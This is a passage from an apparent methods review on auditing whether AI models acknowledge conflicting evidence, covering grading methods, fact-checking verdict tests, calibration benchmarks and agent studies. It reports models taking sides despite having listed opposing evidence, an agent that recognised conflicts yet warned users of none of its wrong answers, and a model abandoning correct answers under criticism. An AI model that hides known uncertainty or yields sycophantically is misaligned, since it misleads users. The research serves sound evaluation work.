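The explanations need grading too, since a model can choose the right verdict and then write as though one side had won. The easiest method is to search for words such as "may", "might" and "suggests". The hedging audit in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* used such a word list to test GPT-4o mini.

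A word list misses replies that hedge but still take a side, and it can also penalise good replies. "Cohort studies find a benefit, genetic studies do not, and no large trial has reported" contains no obvious hedge, but it is a good description of the evidence on drinking.

The threshold for calling a model overconfident is also arbitrary. Suppose 45 of 100 answers on a topic contain no hedge. The model clearly fails if the threshold is one-third, but passes if it is one-half, and no theory justifies either threshold. The auditor should report the rate with its margin of error, here 45% plus or minus 10 points, and compare it with the rate on settled items, where leaving out the hedge is usually right.

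Testing many topics also raises the risk of a false alarm. If an auditor tests 20 topics on which nothing is wrong, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* estimated how often the reported patterns are false when one AI model looks for patterns in another and reports whatever seems convincing. Across its text and image tasks, every such method produced at least 40% false patterns, and some produced almost nothing else. Adding a statistical test with fresh data reduced the rate to around 10%, but also lost about a third of the real patterns. An auditor who finds that a model commits unusually often on nutrition should therefore write new nutrition items and test it again before reporting the pattern.

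### Checking claims against documents

Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, grade the content of a reply instead of its vocabulary. Their method applies when the model has written its reply from a set of documents. An AI model splits the reply into small factual claims and labels each document as supporting a claim, contradicting it or being irrelevant. A claim is in conflict if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. The method then produces two scores, and lower is better for both:

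- ConflictScore-Count is the share of claims that are in conflict.
- ConflictScore-Ratio is the number of contradicting documents divided by the number that either support or contradict the claim, averaged over all claims.

Suppose a model reads two cohort studies that favour moderate drinking and two genetic studies that do not. The claim "moderate drinking protects the heart" has two documents on each side, so it is in conflict and has a ratio of 0.5. The claim "studies disagree about whether moderate drinking protects the heart" should have a ratio of 0, because a document that supports only part of a claim still counts as supporting it.

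The labelling works well. On 2,293 test cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash found 90% of the conflicts and correctly reported no conflict in 98% of the cases without one. Liu and colleagues examined 50 of the errors and traced 28 to mistakes in the test's labels. On the cases drawn from contested questions, which are closest to an audit, the model found 94% of the conflicts but correctly reported no conflict in only 84% of the other cases.

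The scores are harder to interpret because the method may count a balanced sentence as two conflicts. If the model writes "cohort studies found a benefit, but genetic studies did not", the method may split the sentence into two claims, each contradicted by documents on the other side. Liu and colleagues suspect that this affected their results. They asked three models to write reports from conflicting documents, with and without instructions to acknowledge disagreement. The instructions improved the scores only slightly. For Qwen3-32B, the share of claims in conflict was slightly higher with the most detailed instructions (56%) than with a plain request (54%). Either the model ignored the instructions, or it followed them by attributing each finding to its source and lost points for doing so.

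A more serious problem for an audit is that the method counts every document equally, so it would reward false balance. Suppose nine medical reviews say that smoking causes lung cancer and one blog denies it. The method would label the reply "smoking causes lung cancer" as in conflict, but give a perfect score to "sources disagree about whether smoking causes lung cancer". Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the method ignores the reliability of sources and suggest adding weights. Until somebody adds them, an auditor could use the labels to find passages that ignore one side, but should take the verdict on each item from the answer key.

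### Whether graders agree

A grader with the answer key can check more directly whether an explanation takes a side and whether the key allows it. Two graders may still disagree, and their raw agreement rate can hide this, as it did when two reviewers relabelled 20 fact-checks.

The Metacognitive Probe shows how large this effect can be. Oliveira measured agreement among 69 people on 30 items from five tasks, using Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On a task about the limits of knowledge, pairs of people agreed 79% of the time, but alpha was 0.04.

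Alpha was 0.66 on the factual questions and at most 0.13 on the other four tasks. Oliveira had set a standard of 90% raw agreement and an alpha of at least 0.25, which none of the five tasks met. Oliveira blames unclear scoring instructions. But the participants were also answering questions themselves, so some of the disagreement may reflect differences in what they knew.

Automatic scoring is more consistent, though it can still be wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly named the winners of the 1998 Nobel Prize in Physics, but the scorer marked the answer wrong because it included a middle initial that was missing from the key. This was one of the four answers counted as errors for the model on the 12 factual questions.

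### When a different judge reverses the result

Many researchers use an AI model to grade answers, and the choice of grader can determine the outcome. Chang and Geng tested whether criticism made five models change their answers to questions about cause and effect. They had GPT-4o judge the responses to 1,000 cases, and then the more capable GPT-5.2 judge the same responses.

Three of the five models changed category when GPT-5.2 replaced GPT-4o as the judge, even though their responses were the same. With GPT-4o as the judge, criticism seemed to help Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which corrected wrong answers 30 more times than it abandoned right ones. Under GPT-5.2's scoring, Claude abandoned right answers 11 more times than it corrected wrong ones. The share of right answers it gave up under criticism rose from 17% to 33%, and its classification changed from "discerning" to "sycophantic", meaning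 that it gave in whether or not the criticism was sound.

Chang and Geng conclude that scoring with the weaker judge hid a real fault. GPT-4o's results as their default auditor, where it had to name the flaw in a causal argument, give this some support. It was right 86% of the time when it named confounding, but only 33% of the time when it named selection bias. Still, a disagreement between two judges does not show which one is correct, and a stronger model could simply be stricter. Llama 3.3 70B looked more stable under GPT-5.2 than under GPT-4o, however, so the stronger judge was not stricter with every model.

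To check the AI judge, two people who don't know which model wrote each reply can grade a random sample of, say, 200 explanations with the answer key, discuss their disagreements, and then see how often the judge gave the same grade. They should calculate this rate separately for replies that take a side and replies that don't.

Those figures allow a correction. Suppose the judge catches 90% of the replies that take a side and wrongly flags 10% of those that don't. If a model really takes a side in 20% of its replies, the judge will report 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 80% = 26%. Working backwards:

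true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate) = (0.26 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.20

The correction relies on error rates estimated from the human sample, and the judge's error rates may differ between models. If a judge mistakes one model's blunt style for commitment and flags 20% of its balanced replies, that model's reported rate would be 34% even though its true rate is 20%. The human sample should include enough replies from every model to estimate the judge's errors on each one.

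## Whether models say that evidence conflicts

*Cherry-pick Override* is the closest published test to a dialectical confidence audit. Xu gave AI models a claim and the evidence on it, and asked for one of four verdicts: the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, conflicts, or is not enough to tell. Every model answered that the evidence supported or refuted the claim in many cases labelled "conflicting". Xu calls this cherry-pick override, and it is a form of directional commitment.

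### How often models took a side

Xu used 285 claims from the fact-checking dataset AVeriTeC. Its annotators had labelled 150 as having conflicting evidence, 35 as lacking evidence, 50 as supported and 50 as refuted. The models read the evidence that the annotators had collected and did not search for more. A model that took a side on a claim with conflicting evidence had therefore been given the evidence for the other side.

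Three older models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025 and GPT-4o mini from 2024, voted first as a panel. Their majority verdict was "supported" or "refuted" for 28 of the 150 claims with conflicting evidence (18.7%). In about half of these cases, two models outvoted a third that had chosen neither. If a single vote for "conflicting" had decided the verdict, the rate would have fallen to 10%, but the panel's accuracy on supported and refuted claims would have dropped from 78% to 67%.

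Xu then tested four newer models separately, with step-by-step reasoning switched off or kept to a minimum. The constructed conflicts in the table are the contradictory pairs Xu made from VitaminC.

| Model | Took a side on conflicting claims | Took a side on constructed conflicts | Took a side when evidence was lacking | Answered "conflicting" on one-sided claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 38.0% | 8.6% | 9% |
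| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 38.0% | 20.0% | 5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 24.0% | 28.6% | 4% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 36.0% | 20.0% | 18% |

All columns except the constructed conflicts come from AVeriTeC. Mistral Small 4 has the lowest error rate in the first column, but it also gave the most false "conflicting" verdicts on claims with one-sided evidence. Its two error rates add up to 39%, about the same as GPT-5.6 Terra (38%) and slightly worse than Claude Sonnet 5 (35%), so it said "conflicting" more readily without being better at distinguishing conflicting evidence from one-sided evidence.

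The ranking also depends on the test set. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b took a side most often on the AVeriTeC conflicts and least often on the constructed ones. When Xu ran gpt-oss-120b on a second hosting service with the same prompt and claims, it gave the same verdict only 78% of the time, and it took a side on 39% of conflicting claims instead of 48%. Small gaps between models in this table therefore mean very little.

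### What "conflicting" meant in this test

Like AVeriTeC's conflict label, the "conflicting" verdict in this test includes true claims that mislead. Xu also instructs the model to use it when the evidence supports one part of a claim and refutes another. One worked example in the prompt is a claim that a country had 75,000 flu deaths in 2019 and almost none in 2020. The evidence gives 21,909 deaths for 2019 and confirms the figure for 2020. The prompt gives "conflicting" as the right verdict, but the evidence settles both parts of the claim. The first part is false, and most people would call the whole claim false.

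The claim that face masks cause hypoxia has a similar problem. The panel answered "refutes" with 96% average confidence, and Xu presents this as a typical failure. But the evidence on each side concerns different people, so rejecting the claim as worded is defensible.

The percentages therefore measure both whether a model recognises an unresolved question and whether it follows the dataset's rules for using a label. This affects how to interpret Xu's experiment with prompt wording. The main prompt strongly encourages the verdict "conflicting". It lists four situations that call for that verdict, tells the model not to turn a conflict into a refutation, and gives three examples that all end in "conflicting". When Xu instead used a neutral prompt that named the four verdicts and briefly explained each, the four newer models took a side on 59% to 64% of the conflicting claims.

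Xu concludes that the rates from the main prompt are a lower bound. That may be true of the dataset's label, but it doesn't follow for open questions. A bare list of verdicts doesn't specify that "conflicting" includes true but misleading claims, so some of the increase could come from models using the word in its ordinary sense. An intermediate prompt supports this explanation for two of the models. It kept the definition of "conflicting" and the ban on turning conflicts into refutations, but dropped the examples and the list of situations. GPT-5.6 Terra's rate stayed at 29% and Claude Sonnet 5's rose by about 3 points, which suggests that they mainly needed a definition of the label. The other two models depended on the examples as well, with gpt-oss-120b's rate rising to 62% and Mistral Small 4's to 47%.

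Although an audit prompt is closer to the neutral version, an auditor shouldn't expect commitment rates of 60%, because balanced items leave out the misleading and half-true claims that AVeriTeC includes.

### Recognising a conflict without reporting it

A model that takes a side may have missed the opposing evidence, or recognised it and taken a side anyway. To find out which, Xu gave each model the same claim and evidence in a new conversation, without mentioning verdicts or the model's earlier answer. Xu asked only whether the evidence contained both significant support and significant refutation, and required an exact quotation for each.

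GPT-5.6 Terra had taken a side on 44 conflicting claims. When asked afresh, it found evidence on both sides for 29 of them (66%). Claude Sonnet 5 did so for 28 of 45 (62%). On supported and refuted claims that they had judged correctly, the models reported evidence on both sides only 8% and 12% of the time, so they were not simply finding two sides everywhere.

Before running this check, Xu decided to trust it only for models that found both sides in at least 70% of the claims they had themselves called conflicting. The other two models fell short, with 56% for gpt-oss-120b and 54% for Mistral Small 4, so the check cannot show whether they had noticed the conflicts.

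A further experiment gives more direct evidence. Each model listed the evidence for and against a claim, then gave a verdict with its list in view. GPT-5.6 Terra still took a side on 27 conflicting claims, and for 18 of those it had listed evidence against the side it chose. Claude Sonnet 5 took a side on 33, and had listed evidence against its choice for 23 of them. The typical list contained two pieces of opposing evidence.

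This is probably not a mistake in some cases, because evidence can settle a matter even when there is significant evidence on both sides. A careful reader can quote a passage against a claim and still think that the passages in its favour are much stronger. Counting such verdicts as errors means trusting the dataset's labels, which people have not confirmed. The fresh question also directs the model's attention to both sides, so it shows what the model can find when prompted, not what it considered when it chose a verdict.

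Still, given this result, an auditor who sees a model take a side cannot conclude that it overlooked the other side. The auditor can check whether it did by asking the model for the strongest evidence on each side, as one branch of the audit does.

The model's confidence is a poor substitute for asking that question. When the panel took a side on a conflicting claim, its average confidence was 90%, compared with 93% when it correctly judged a one-sided claim. Token probabilities were even less useful to Xu. In the run that recorded them, gpt-oss-120b took a side on 57 conflicting claims, and "conflicting" was never among the 20 most likely options when it wrote its verdict. The required format put a short explanation before the verdict, so the model had already committed to a side by then.

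### Listing the evidence first

Models that can find a conflict when asked may take sides less often if they look for it before they answer. In Xu's experiment, listing the evidence first reduced side-taking on conflicting claims from 30% to 22% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 48% to 39% for gpt-oss-120b, with no clear rise in false "conflicting" verdicts. It made no clear difference for Mistral Small 4.

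GPT-5.6 Terra became more likely to say that evidence conflicts, but no better at recognising when it does. It took a side on 18% of conflicting claims, down from 29%, which was the largest apparent improvement. However, its false "conflicting" verdicts on the 100 claims with one-sided evidence rose from 9 to 20, so the two error rates add up to 38% both before and after the change.

Xu did not test why this happened. One likely reason is that a model asked for evidence on each side tends to list something for both. A minor qualification can then look like an opposing case, especially when the model rereads its list before choosing a verdict. An auditor who adds written cases for both claims could create the same problem, and should also try those cases on settled items.

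### Missing evidence and conflicting evidence

Models also took sides when there was too little evidence. The panel did so on 6 of the 35 claims in that category (17%), close to its 18.7% on conflicting claims. All four newer models took a side less often when evidence was lacking than when it conflicted, though for Mistral Small 4 the difference was tiny. On the constructed set, three of the four took a side more often when evidence was lacking. With only 35 AVeriTeC claims and 50 constructed ones in this category, the safest conclusion is Xu's, that models underuse both the conflicting-evidence and the insufficient-evidence verdicts.

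A system that lacks evidence can search for more, but one that already has strong evidence on both sides may gain nothing from another search and should report the conflict instead.

When the panel declined to take a side, it usually gave the right reason. It answered "not enough evidence" for 24 of the 35 claims that lacked evidence and "conflicting" for 5. For the 150 claims with conflicting evidence, it answered "conflicting" 116 times and "not enough evidence" 6 times. So these models can distinguish missing evidence from conflicting evidence when the answer options include both.

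Without separate options, the distinction mostly disappears. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied Moore's paradox, the oddness of sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." They described a speaker called Robin to 12 models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and versions of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, and asked how likely she was to say each of four sentences. If a gate might be closed, for example, she could say that it was closed, that it wasn't, that she didn't know, or that it was closed but she didn't believe it.

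In one situation, Robin had no evidence. In another, the gate looked closed from one side but not from the other, and she had formed no view. The models rated "I don't know" as the most likely thing for her to say in both. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave that sentence 84% of its total rating when she had no evidence and 76% when the evidence conflicted. Gemma 4 12B gave it 82% and 68%.

The models distinguished even less between having no evidence and having conflicting evidence when the question was reversed. Zheng and colleagues told the models that Robin had said "I don't know" and asked them to rate 12 possible situations. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 18% of its rating to the situation with no evidence and 17% to the one with conflicting evidence.

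A person in either situation would naturally say "I don't know", and the study offered no sentence meaning "the evidence is mixed", so this isn't a failure by the models. The study wasn't designed to test this distinction, but it shows why an auditor should not treat "I don't know" as a sign that a model has recognised conflicting evidence.

### Acknowledging a dispute in an open answer

Models look much better when they can write a paragraph. DebateQA tested 12 models, most of them from 2024, on 1,000 debatable questions without hinting that the questions were debatable. A separate AI model then checked whether each answer acknowledged a debate.

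GPT-4o said that the evidence conflicts in 95% or 98% of its answers, depending on which of two AI graders checked them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 86% or 92%, and Phi-3 mini scored lowest, at 72% or 79%. When the researchers told five of the models that the questions were debatable and asked for detail, the rate rose to at least 96% for each.

These scores don't show whether an answer takes a side, because DebateQA's yes-or-no check can give full credit to an answer that mentions the debate but leans heavily towards one view. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) uses finer labels for answers based on two contradictory documents. Its AI grader separates answers that simply choose a side, answers that mention the contradiction but lean towards one document, and answers that leave it unresolved.

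DebateQA also has no settled questions, so a model that called everything debatable would score 100%. Even Qwen2 0.5B, a tiny model that gave some of the least informative answers, acknowledged a debate roughly 80% of the time.

Some of the disputes are not evenly matched either. One question is how crop circles form, and an illustration of the dataset includes the view that extraterrestrials made them. A reply that treated this as a serious possibility could earn credit for acknowledging a debate, whereas an auditor would mark it down for false balance. Xu and colleagues warn that their measure could be misused to produce models that present settled facts as open. The AI graders also matched human labels at most 80% of the time, so differences of a few points between models mean little.

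### Taking sides as a judge or debater

In the no-consensus study, Radharapu and colleagues found that the same models could be neutral in one role and take sides in another. They tested five models that are now old: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Mistral 7B, and Llama 3.1 in two sizes.

When models answered a question directly, they could agree, disagree or call the matter debatable, and they often chose the neutral answer. They were most neutral on controversial questions, matters of taste and unsolved scientific problems. But this depended on the options they were given, as GPT-4o often picked a side in early trials where the prompt did not name a neutral answer.

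In the judging role, another copy of the model wrote an argument of up to 100 words for each side, and the judge chose the better one or called a tie. All five models were less neutral in this role than when they answered directly. In the debating role, two copies argued for three rounds and a third judged the debate. Neutrality also fell in this role on most kinds of question, with exceptions such as Llama 3.1 8B, which became more neutral about social norms.

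Most of these questions concern values, taste or interpretation, but a few would suit an audit. One is whether cranberry juice helps prevent urinary tract infections. Radharapu and colleagues describe the results as mixed. Models acting as judges tended to default to "no" on questions of this kind.

However, a judge could prefer one essay and still treat the question as wide open. The researchers prompted the judges to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and depth, and found that reasoning and presentation influenced the verdicts.

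Radharapu and colleagues suspect that the judges had stances of their own, because each judge's share of ties stayed about the same whichever models debated. But a steady share of ties shows only how readily a judge declares a winner. Testing for a stance would require checking whether the judge keeps favouring the same side when the quality of the arguments changes.

### Agents that notice a conflict and do not mention it

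An agent, a model that searches the web and uses other tools over many steps, has more chances to lose track of a conflict before it answers. Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues studied this in *Accurate but Not Humble* (October 2026). For each model, they selected questions it was confidently wrong about, so that good evidence should contradict its belief, and control questions without such a conflict.

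An AI judge read the agent's intermediate steps and decided whether it had recognised a conflict. The resulting score, out of 100, falls if the agent misses conflicts or reports them on control questions. The judge then read only the final answer and, if it was wrong, checked whether the agent had warned the user of any uncertainty.

The largest gap came from Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, on BrowseComp, a set of difficult web-search questions. It scored 90 for recognising conflicts and 0 for warning the user. It answered about 45% of the 116 conflict questions wrongly, and gave no warning with any of those roughly 50 answers. The gap was smaller on MoNaCo, a set of questions that require many documents, where Claude Code scored 34 for recognition and gave a warning with 14% of its wrong answers.

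The questions in this study have known answers, unlike balanced items. An agent that answers confidently may have looked into a contradiction and wrongly concluded that it was resolved, or it may have failed to report a conflict it still treated as unresolved. Sun and colleagues' measure does not separate these cases. The AI judge was also imperfect, matching the majority label of three people on only 72% of the 50 final answers they checked.

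In a simpler part of the study, which comes closer to a balanced item, the agents received factual questions, each with two passages that gave contradictory answers. By the study's scoring, the agent running GPT-5 got 97% of these questions wrong and acknowledged uncertainty in only 3% of its wrong answers. An agent running the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B got 94% wrong but acknowledged uncertainty in 49% of those answers.

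The agents expressed more doubt when Sun and colleagues added a short instruction to consider other readings of the evidence and name unresolved conflicts. On MoNaCo, the share of GPT-5's wrong answers that came with a warning rose from 2% to 61%, and Claude Code's rose from 14% to 61%. But GPT-5's accuracy score fell from 30% to 23%, and most other combinations of agent and task showed a similar trade-off. As with GPT-5.6 Terra's lists of evidence, an instruction that makes a model more cautious does not necessarily improve its judgement.

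### Whether these results disagree

GPT-4o acknowledged a debate in at least 95% of its DebateQA answers, but it became much more likely to take sides when it judged arguments in the no-consensus study. The two studies' questions partly overlap. The results are compatible because a paragraph can say that researchers disagree and still reach a conclusion, while a verdict can only do one or the other.

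The best evidence that the format matters comes from comparisons within individual studies. Radharapu and colleagues used the same questions in every role, and Xu used the same claims and evidence for the verdict and for the fresh question about conflict. In both studies, models acknowledged two sides in one format and chose a side in another. Neither comparison changed only the format, because the judges in the no-consensus study had essays to read, and Xu's fresh question pointed the models towards the conflict.

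Format can't explain all of the difference between studies, because Xu's four newer models received the same prompt and still took a side on 21% to 48% of AVeriTeC conflicts, depending on the model. None of these studies tested current models on the same balanced and settled items in all three formats (open questions, four-way verdicts and arguments to judge), so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the format and how much from the models and questions.

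An auditor should therefore test a model in the format people will use. A company that wants a model to issue fact-checking verdicts has to test those verdicts, even if the model sounds balanced in conversation.

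## Whether stated probabilities follow the evidence

A model can describe the evidence for a claim as conflicting and still give the claim a probability that doesn't fit that evidence. Several studies have therefore varied the evidence in the prompt and recorded how the model's stated probability changed. The largest, *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (October 2026), introduced a test called EDB-Bio.

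EDB-Bio contains 96,000 hypotheses for training models and 6,000 for testing them. They concern how drugs change the activity of genes in cancer cells, which genes those cells need to grow, and which genetic variants influence which human traits. Each hypothesis has been tested in a real study, but the result is hidden from the model. The model receives up to 16 other results, some related and some irrelevant, and estimates the probability that the hidden result supports the hypothesis. The researchers chose the hypotheses so that the hidden results support half of them.

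One hypothesis is that the cancer drug encorafenib raises the activity of the gene LINC00342 in a line of stomach cancer cells. The model is given results showing that the drug lowered the gene's activity in a line of lung cells and raised it by about the same amount in a line of skin cells. The other four results provide little evidence either way. The item looks much like a balanced one, except that an experiment has tested the hypothesis directly and found that the drug does raise the gene's activity.

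### Good ranking, badly placed numbers

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol could distinguish more likely hypotheses from less likely ones, with AUROCs of 0.752 and 0.737 respectively. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

The models' probabilities were much worse than their rankings. Claude's Brier score was 0.277 and GPT-5.6-Sol's was 0.288, both worse than the 0.25 a model would get by answering 50% every time. Both confidence intervals lay entirely above 0.25. The only exception was Claude's score of 0.202 on genetic variants.

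The main problem was that hypotheses turned out to be true more often than the models' probabilities implied. The researchers call this underconfidence, which is easy to misread as probabilities that are too close to 50%. A model that gives a hypothesis 10% can be underconfident in this sense while being 90% confident that the hypothesis is false. In an audit, the same answer on a balanced item would be a strong commitment to the antithesis.

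It was reasonable for a model to start with a low probability. In the original data, only about 9% of the drug measurements show a significant change, and cancer cells depend on the gene in about 10% of the gene and cell-line pairs. The researchers selected hypotheses to raise the share to half, but the standard prompt did not mention this. If a model starts at 10% (odds of 1:9) and correctly reads the evidence as 4:1 in favour, it will answer 31%, while a model that starts at 50% and reads the evidence the same way will answer 80%.

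Telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration only modestly and made their rankings of the hypotheses worse. A statistical correction worked better. The researchers fitted a formula to hypotheses with known outcomes and used it to rescale the models' probabilities on other hypotheses. Claude's Brier score improved from 0.277 to 0.200 and GPT-5.6-Sol's from 0.288 to 0.206, and their rankings barely changed. An auditor cannot apply this correction to balanced items, because those items have no known outcomes to fit the formula to.

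### Confidence in a claim and confidence in an answer

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, seem to have found the opposite problem. In a preregistered study, with the analysis plan published in advance, they tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on questions with known answers. The models were overconfident, averaging 88% confidence in their answers but getting 79% right.

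The two results are compatible because they measure different things. In EDB-Bio, the model estimates the probability of a claim that somebody else wrote, while Michael and colleagues mostly asked how likely the model's own answer was to be right. If a model that gives a hypothesis a 10% probability had to answer "true" or "false", it would answer "false" with 90% confidence. If only 70% of such answers were right, Michael and colleagues would call the model overconfident.

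One of their question sets, LifeEval, is closer to an audit because each question has a correct probability even though nobody knows the outcome. The prompt gives a person's sex and an age they have already reached. The model guesses the person's age at death, then states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US government life tables supply the correct probability.

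With a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the real probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, their confidence was 80.5% and the real probability was 92.0%. Their confidence therefore rose with the wider margin, but by 46 percentage points instead of 82. Psychologists have long observed this pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect.

Models trained to reason before answering did much better on LifeEval. Their average confidence was 53.5%, almost the same as the real probability of 54.2%. The other models averaged 66.5% confidence, while the real probability was 52.8%. Claude Haiku 3 was the extreme case: its confidence averaged 80% and hardly changed with the difficulty of the question.

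A balanced item is about as hard as a two-sided question can be, so the hard-easy effect gives some reason to expect models to be overconfident on it. The reasoning models' good results on LifeEval may not carry over to balanced items, because the margin in a LifeEval prompt makes the difficulty obvious, while on a balanced item the model has to infer it from the evidence.

### How far one result should move the number

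For 768 of the EDB-Bio hypotheses, the researchers revealed the results one at a time and recorded the model's probability after each. They expressed each change as the log Bayes factor it implied for the new result, in decibans. On average, every model raised its probability after a supporting result and lowered it after an opposing one. Most models changed it little after an inconclusive result.

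To test whether the model changed its stated probabilities by the right amount, the researchers sorted the changes into five groups, from large falls to large rises. Among cases that started from similar probabilities, they compared how often the hypothesis was true after large changes and after changes close to zero. This comparison gives a slope, which is 1 if changes of 10 decibans go with a real difference of 10 decibans in the odds. A slope below 1 means that the model overreacts.

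Qwen3, the open-weight model, had a slope of 0.13 without step-by-step thinking. If one result moved its stated probability from 50% to 91%, a change of 10 decibans, the outcomes would justify a change of only 1.3 decibans, to 57%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol overreacted less, but their slopes were also clearly below 1.

The slope probably exaggerates the problem. Each probability came from a single run, and a model's answer varies between runs, so some of the recorded changes were random. Random changes are unrelated to the truth and pull the slope towards zero. An auditor who wants to measure updates should average several runs before and after adding the evidence.

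A model can overreact to single results and still move little towards the truth overall, because the rises and falls in its probability cancel out. After 16 results, Claude's probability had moved towards the truth by an average of 1.4 decibans, equivalent to going from 50% to 58%. That was the smallest movement of any model tested.

Claude also seemed to give some results the wrong weight. On the drug hypotheses, it gave a broad summary of a drug's effects across all genes more weight, relative to measurements of the gene in question, than biologists thought it should. The researchers note that the biologists' ranking of the evidence could be wrong instead.

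The order of the results mattered little for the frontier models. The researchers placed one supporting result first, fourth, seventh or tenth in a list of ten. Claude's probability was lower when the result came first, but only by 0.27 decibans, or about 1.5 percentage points for a probability near 50%. GPT-5.6-Sol showed no clear effect. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* found a far larger order effect of 23 points for GPT-5 mini. However, the other nine results in each EDB-Bio list were neutral, so this experiment did not test whether the order of supporting and opposing results matters.

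### What training on outcomes changed

The researchers then trained Qwen3 on the 96,000 hypotheses. They rewarded each answer with 1 minus its Brier score, a strictly proper scoring rule.

The trained models are called Ibis0. In the version that answers without step-by-step thinking, the Brier score improved from 0.334 to 0.193 and the slope rose from 0.13 to 0.89. The slope's interval included 1, so this version may not have overreacted. Its AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.77, slightly higher than either frontier model's.

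A second version computes its probability directly instead of writing it as text. It had the best Brier score of all, 0.177, but a slope of only 0.41. It also had the largest order effect of any model tested, about 1 deciban. A model can therefore forecast well overall while giving individual results the wrong weight.

The researchers also trained this second version on two areas of biology at a time and tested it on the third. It kept between 58% and 86% of the improvement in calibration, but practically none of the improvement in telling true hypotheses from false ones. So the model had learned roughly what range its probabilities should fall in, but not which hypotheses in an unfamiliar area were more likely. Even the improvement in calibration may not apply more widely, because half of the hypotheses were true in every area. The model could have learned just to keep its probabilities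 centred on 50%, which would score well on the balanced items of an audit.

### False and irrelevant text

EDB-Bio uses real measurements as evidence. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, instead used text, some of it correct and some deliberately false. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o questions on science, trivia and arithmetic, with different passages added to the prompt. They judged the models by Bayesian epistemology, the view that beliefs are probabilities and should change with the evidence. Supporting evidence should raise the model's confidence, opposing evidence should lower it, and irrelevant text should leave it unchanged.

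GPT-4o gave these results on 200 science questions:

| Text added to the question | Stated confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 73.0% |
| A correct explanation | 98.6% | 91.5% |
| A correct explanation, plus half as many sentences contradicting it | 97.7% | 90.5% |
| Only contradicting sentences | 87.5% | 67.5% |
| An explanation for a different science question | 86.1% | 70.0% |

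The contradictions in the third row lowered GPT-4o's confidence by less than one percentage point. Kim and colleagues also found little change in confidence when they added as many false sentences as true ones. The models' accuracy barely fell either, so they could apparently recognise which sentences were true and had good reason to disregard the rest. Their steady confidence therefore doesn't show that they ignore conflict, and the experiment gives little idea of how they would handle two credible studies that disagree.

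The last row is more useful to an auditor. An explanation for another science question contains no evidence about the one being asked, yet it lowered GPT-4o's confidence by six points. GPT-3.5 Turbo's confidence fell by 14 points and its accuracy dropped from 67% to 53%, so the text seems to have distracted it. When Kim and colleagues used text from a different subject, such as arithmetic, confidence stayed closer to its original level. If a model becomes less confident after an auditor adds written cases to the prompt, the cases may have distracted it rather than persuaded it.

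### Conflicting symptoms

In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, Nazzal (2026) varied conflicting evidence and missing information separately. The main model, GPT-4.1 nano (a small model from 2025), read descriptions of 45 invented patients and decided whether each had probable Alzheimer-type disease or cognitive problems caused by depression. Some descriptions included symptoms of both conditions, and others left out information such as test results.

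The model did worst when there was moderate evidence for Alzheimer-type disease along with some signs of depression. Its average confidence was 72.8%, but only 44.4% of its answers were correct.

That is a large gap, but it comes from only nine answers, using three versions of the prompt for each of three patients. The model got four right, and its five errors could have come from two patients. In the matching condition, with moderate evidence for depression and some signs of Alzheimer-type disease, it got all nine right. Across all the patients with a correct diagnosis, it was right 93.5% of the time, well above its average confidence of 78%. GPT-5.5 made no errors on the same cases. This kind of case is worth testing with many more patients, but the result can't show how overconfident models usually are when evidence conflicts.

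Nazzal also estimated how each kind of difficulty affected confidence across all 135 answers. Missing information lowered confidence by 4.8 points, while conflicting symptoms had almost no effect. In Nazzal's view, the model responded properly to missing information but not to conflicting symptoms.

This is not necessarily a fault. The analysis had already adjusted for how strongly the symptoms favoured one diagnosis overall, and strong signs of both conditions can support the same probability as a few signs of one.

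### Counting the same source more than once

Bayes' rule also requires a reader to allow for reports that depend on each other. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, tested whether LLMs do this, using invented evidence. Two sources each issued three reports on whether something was true, and each report had a 65% chance of being right. In some cases the three reports from a source were exact copies, in others their errors were independent, and the rest fell in between. The prompt explained all this, so every case had one correct probability, which could be calculated exactly.

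Suppose a reader starts at 50% and sees three reports from one source that all say "true". The probability should rise to 86% if the reports' errors are independent, but only to 65%, the same as after a single report, if the reports are copies. At the two intermediate levels of dependence in the study, the correct answers are 74% and 69%.

A common remedy for double counting is to tell the model to count each source only once. When the errors were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed this instruction in all 744 cases, which raised their average squared distance from the correct probability by 0.044. This increase is almost exactly the error built into the rule, so their answers must have been nearly perfect before they received the instruction.

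For Claude Haiku 5.5, the instruction increased the squared error by about 0.030 when the reports were independent and reduced it by the same amount when they were copies. GPT-6 Luna followed the rule in only 165 of the 744 independent cases, yet its answers improved slightly. Adding a warning about double counting to every prompt is therefore risky in an audit, since it can lower the confidence of a model that was already counting correctly.

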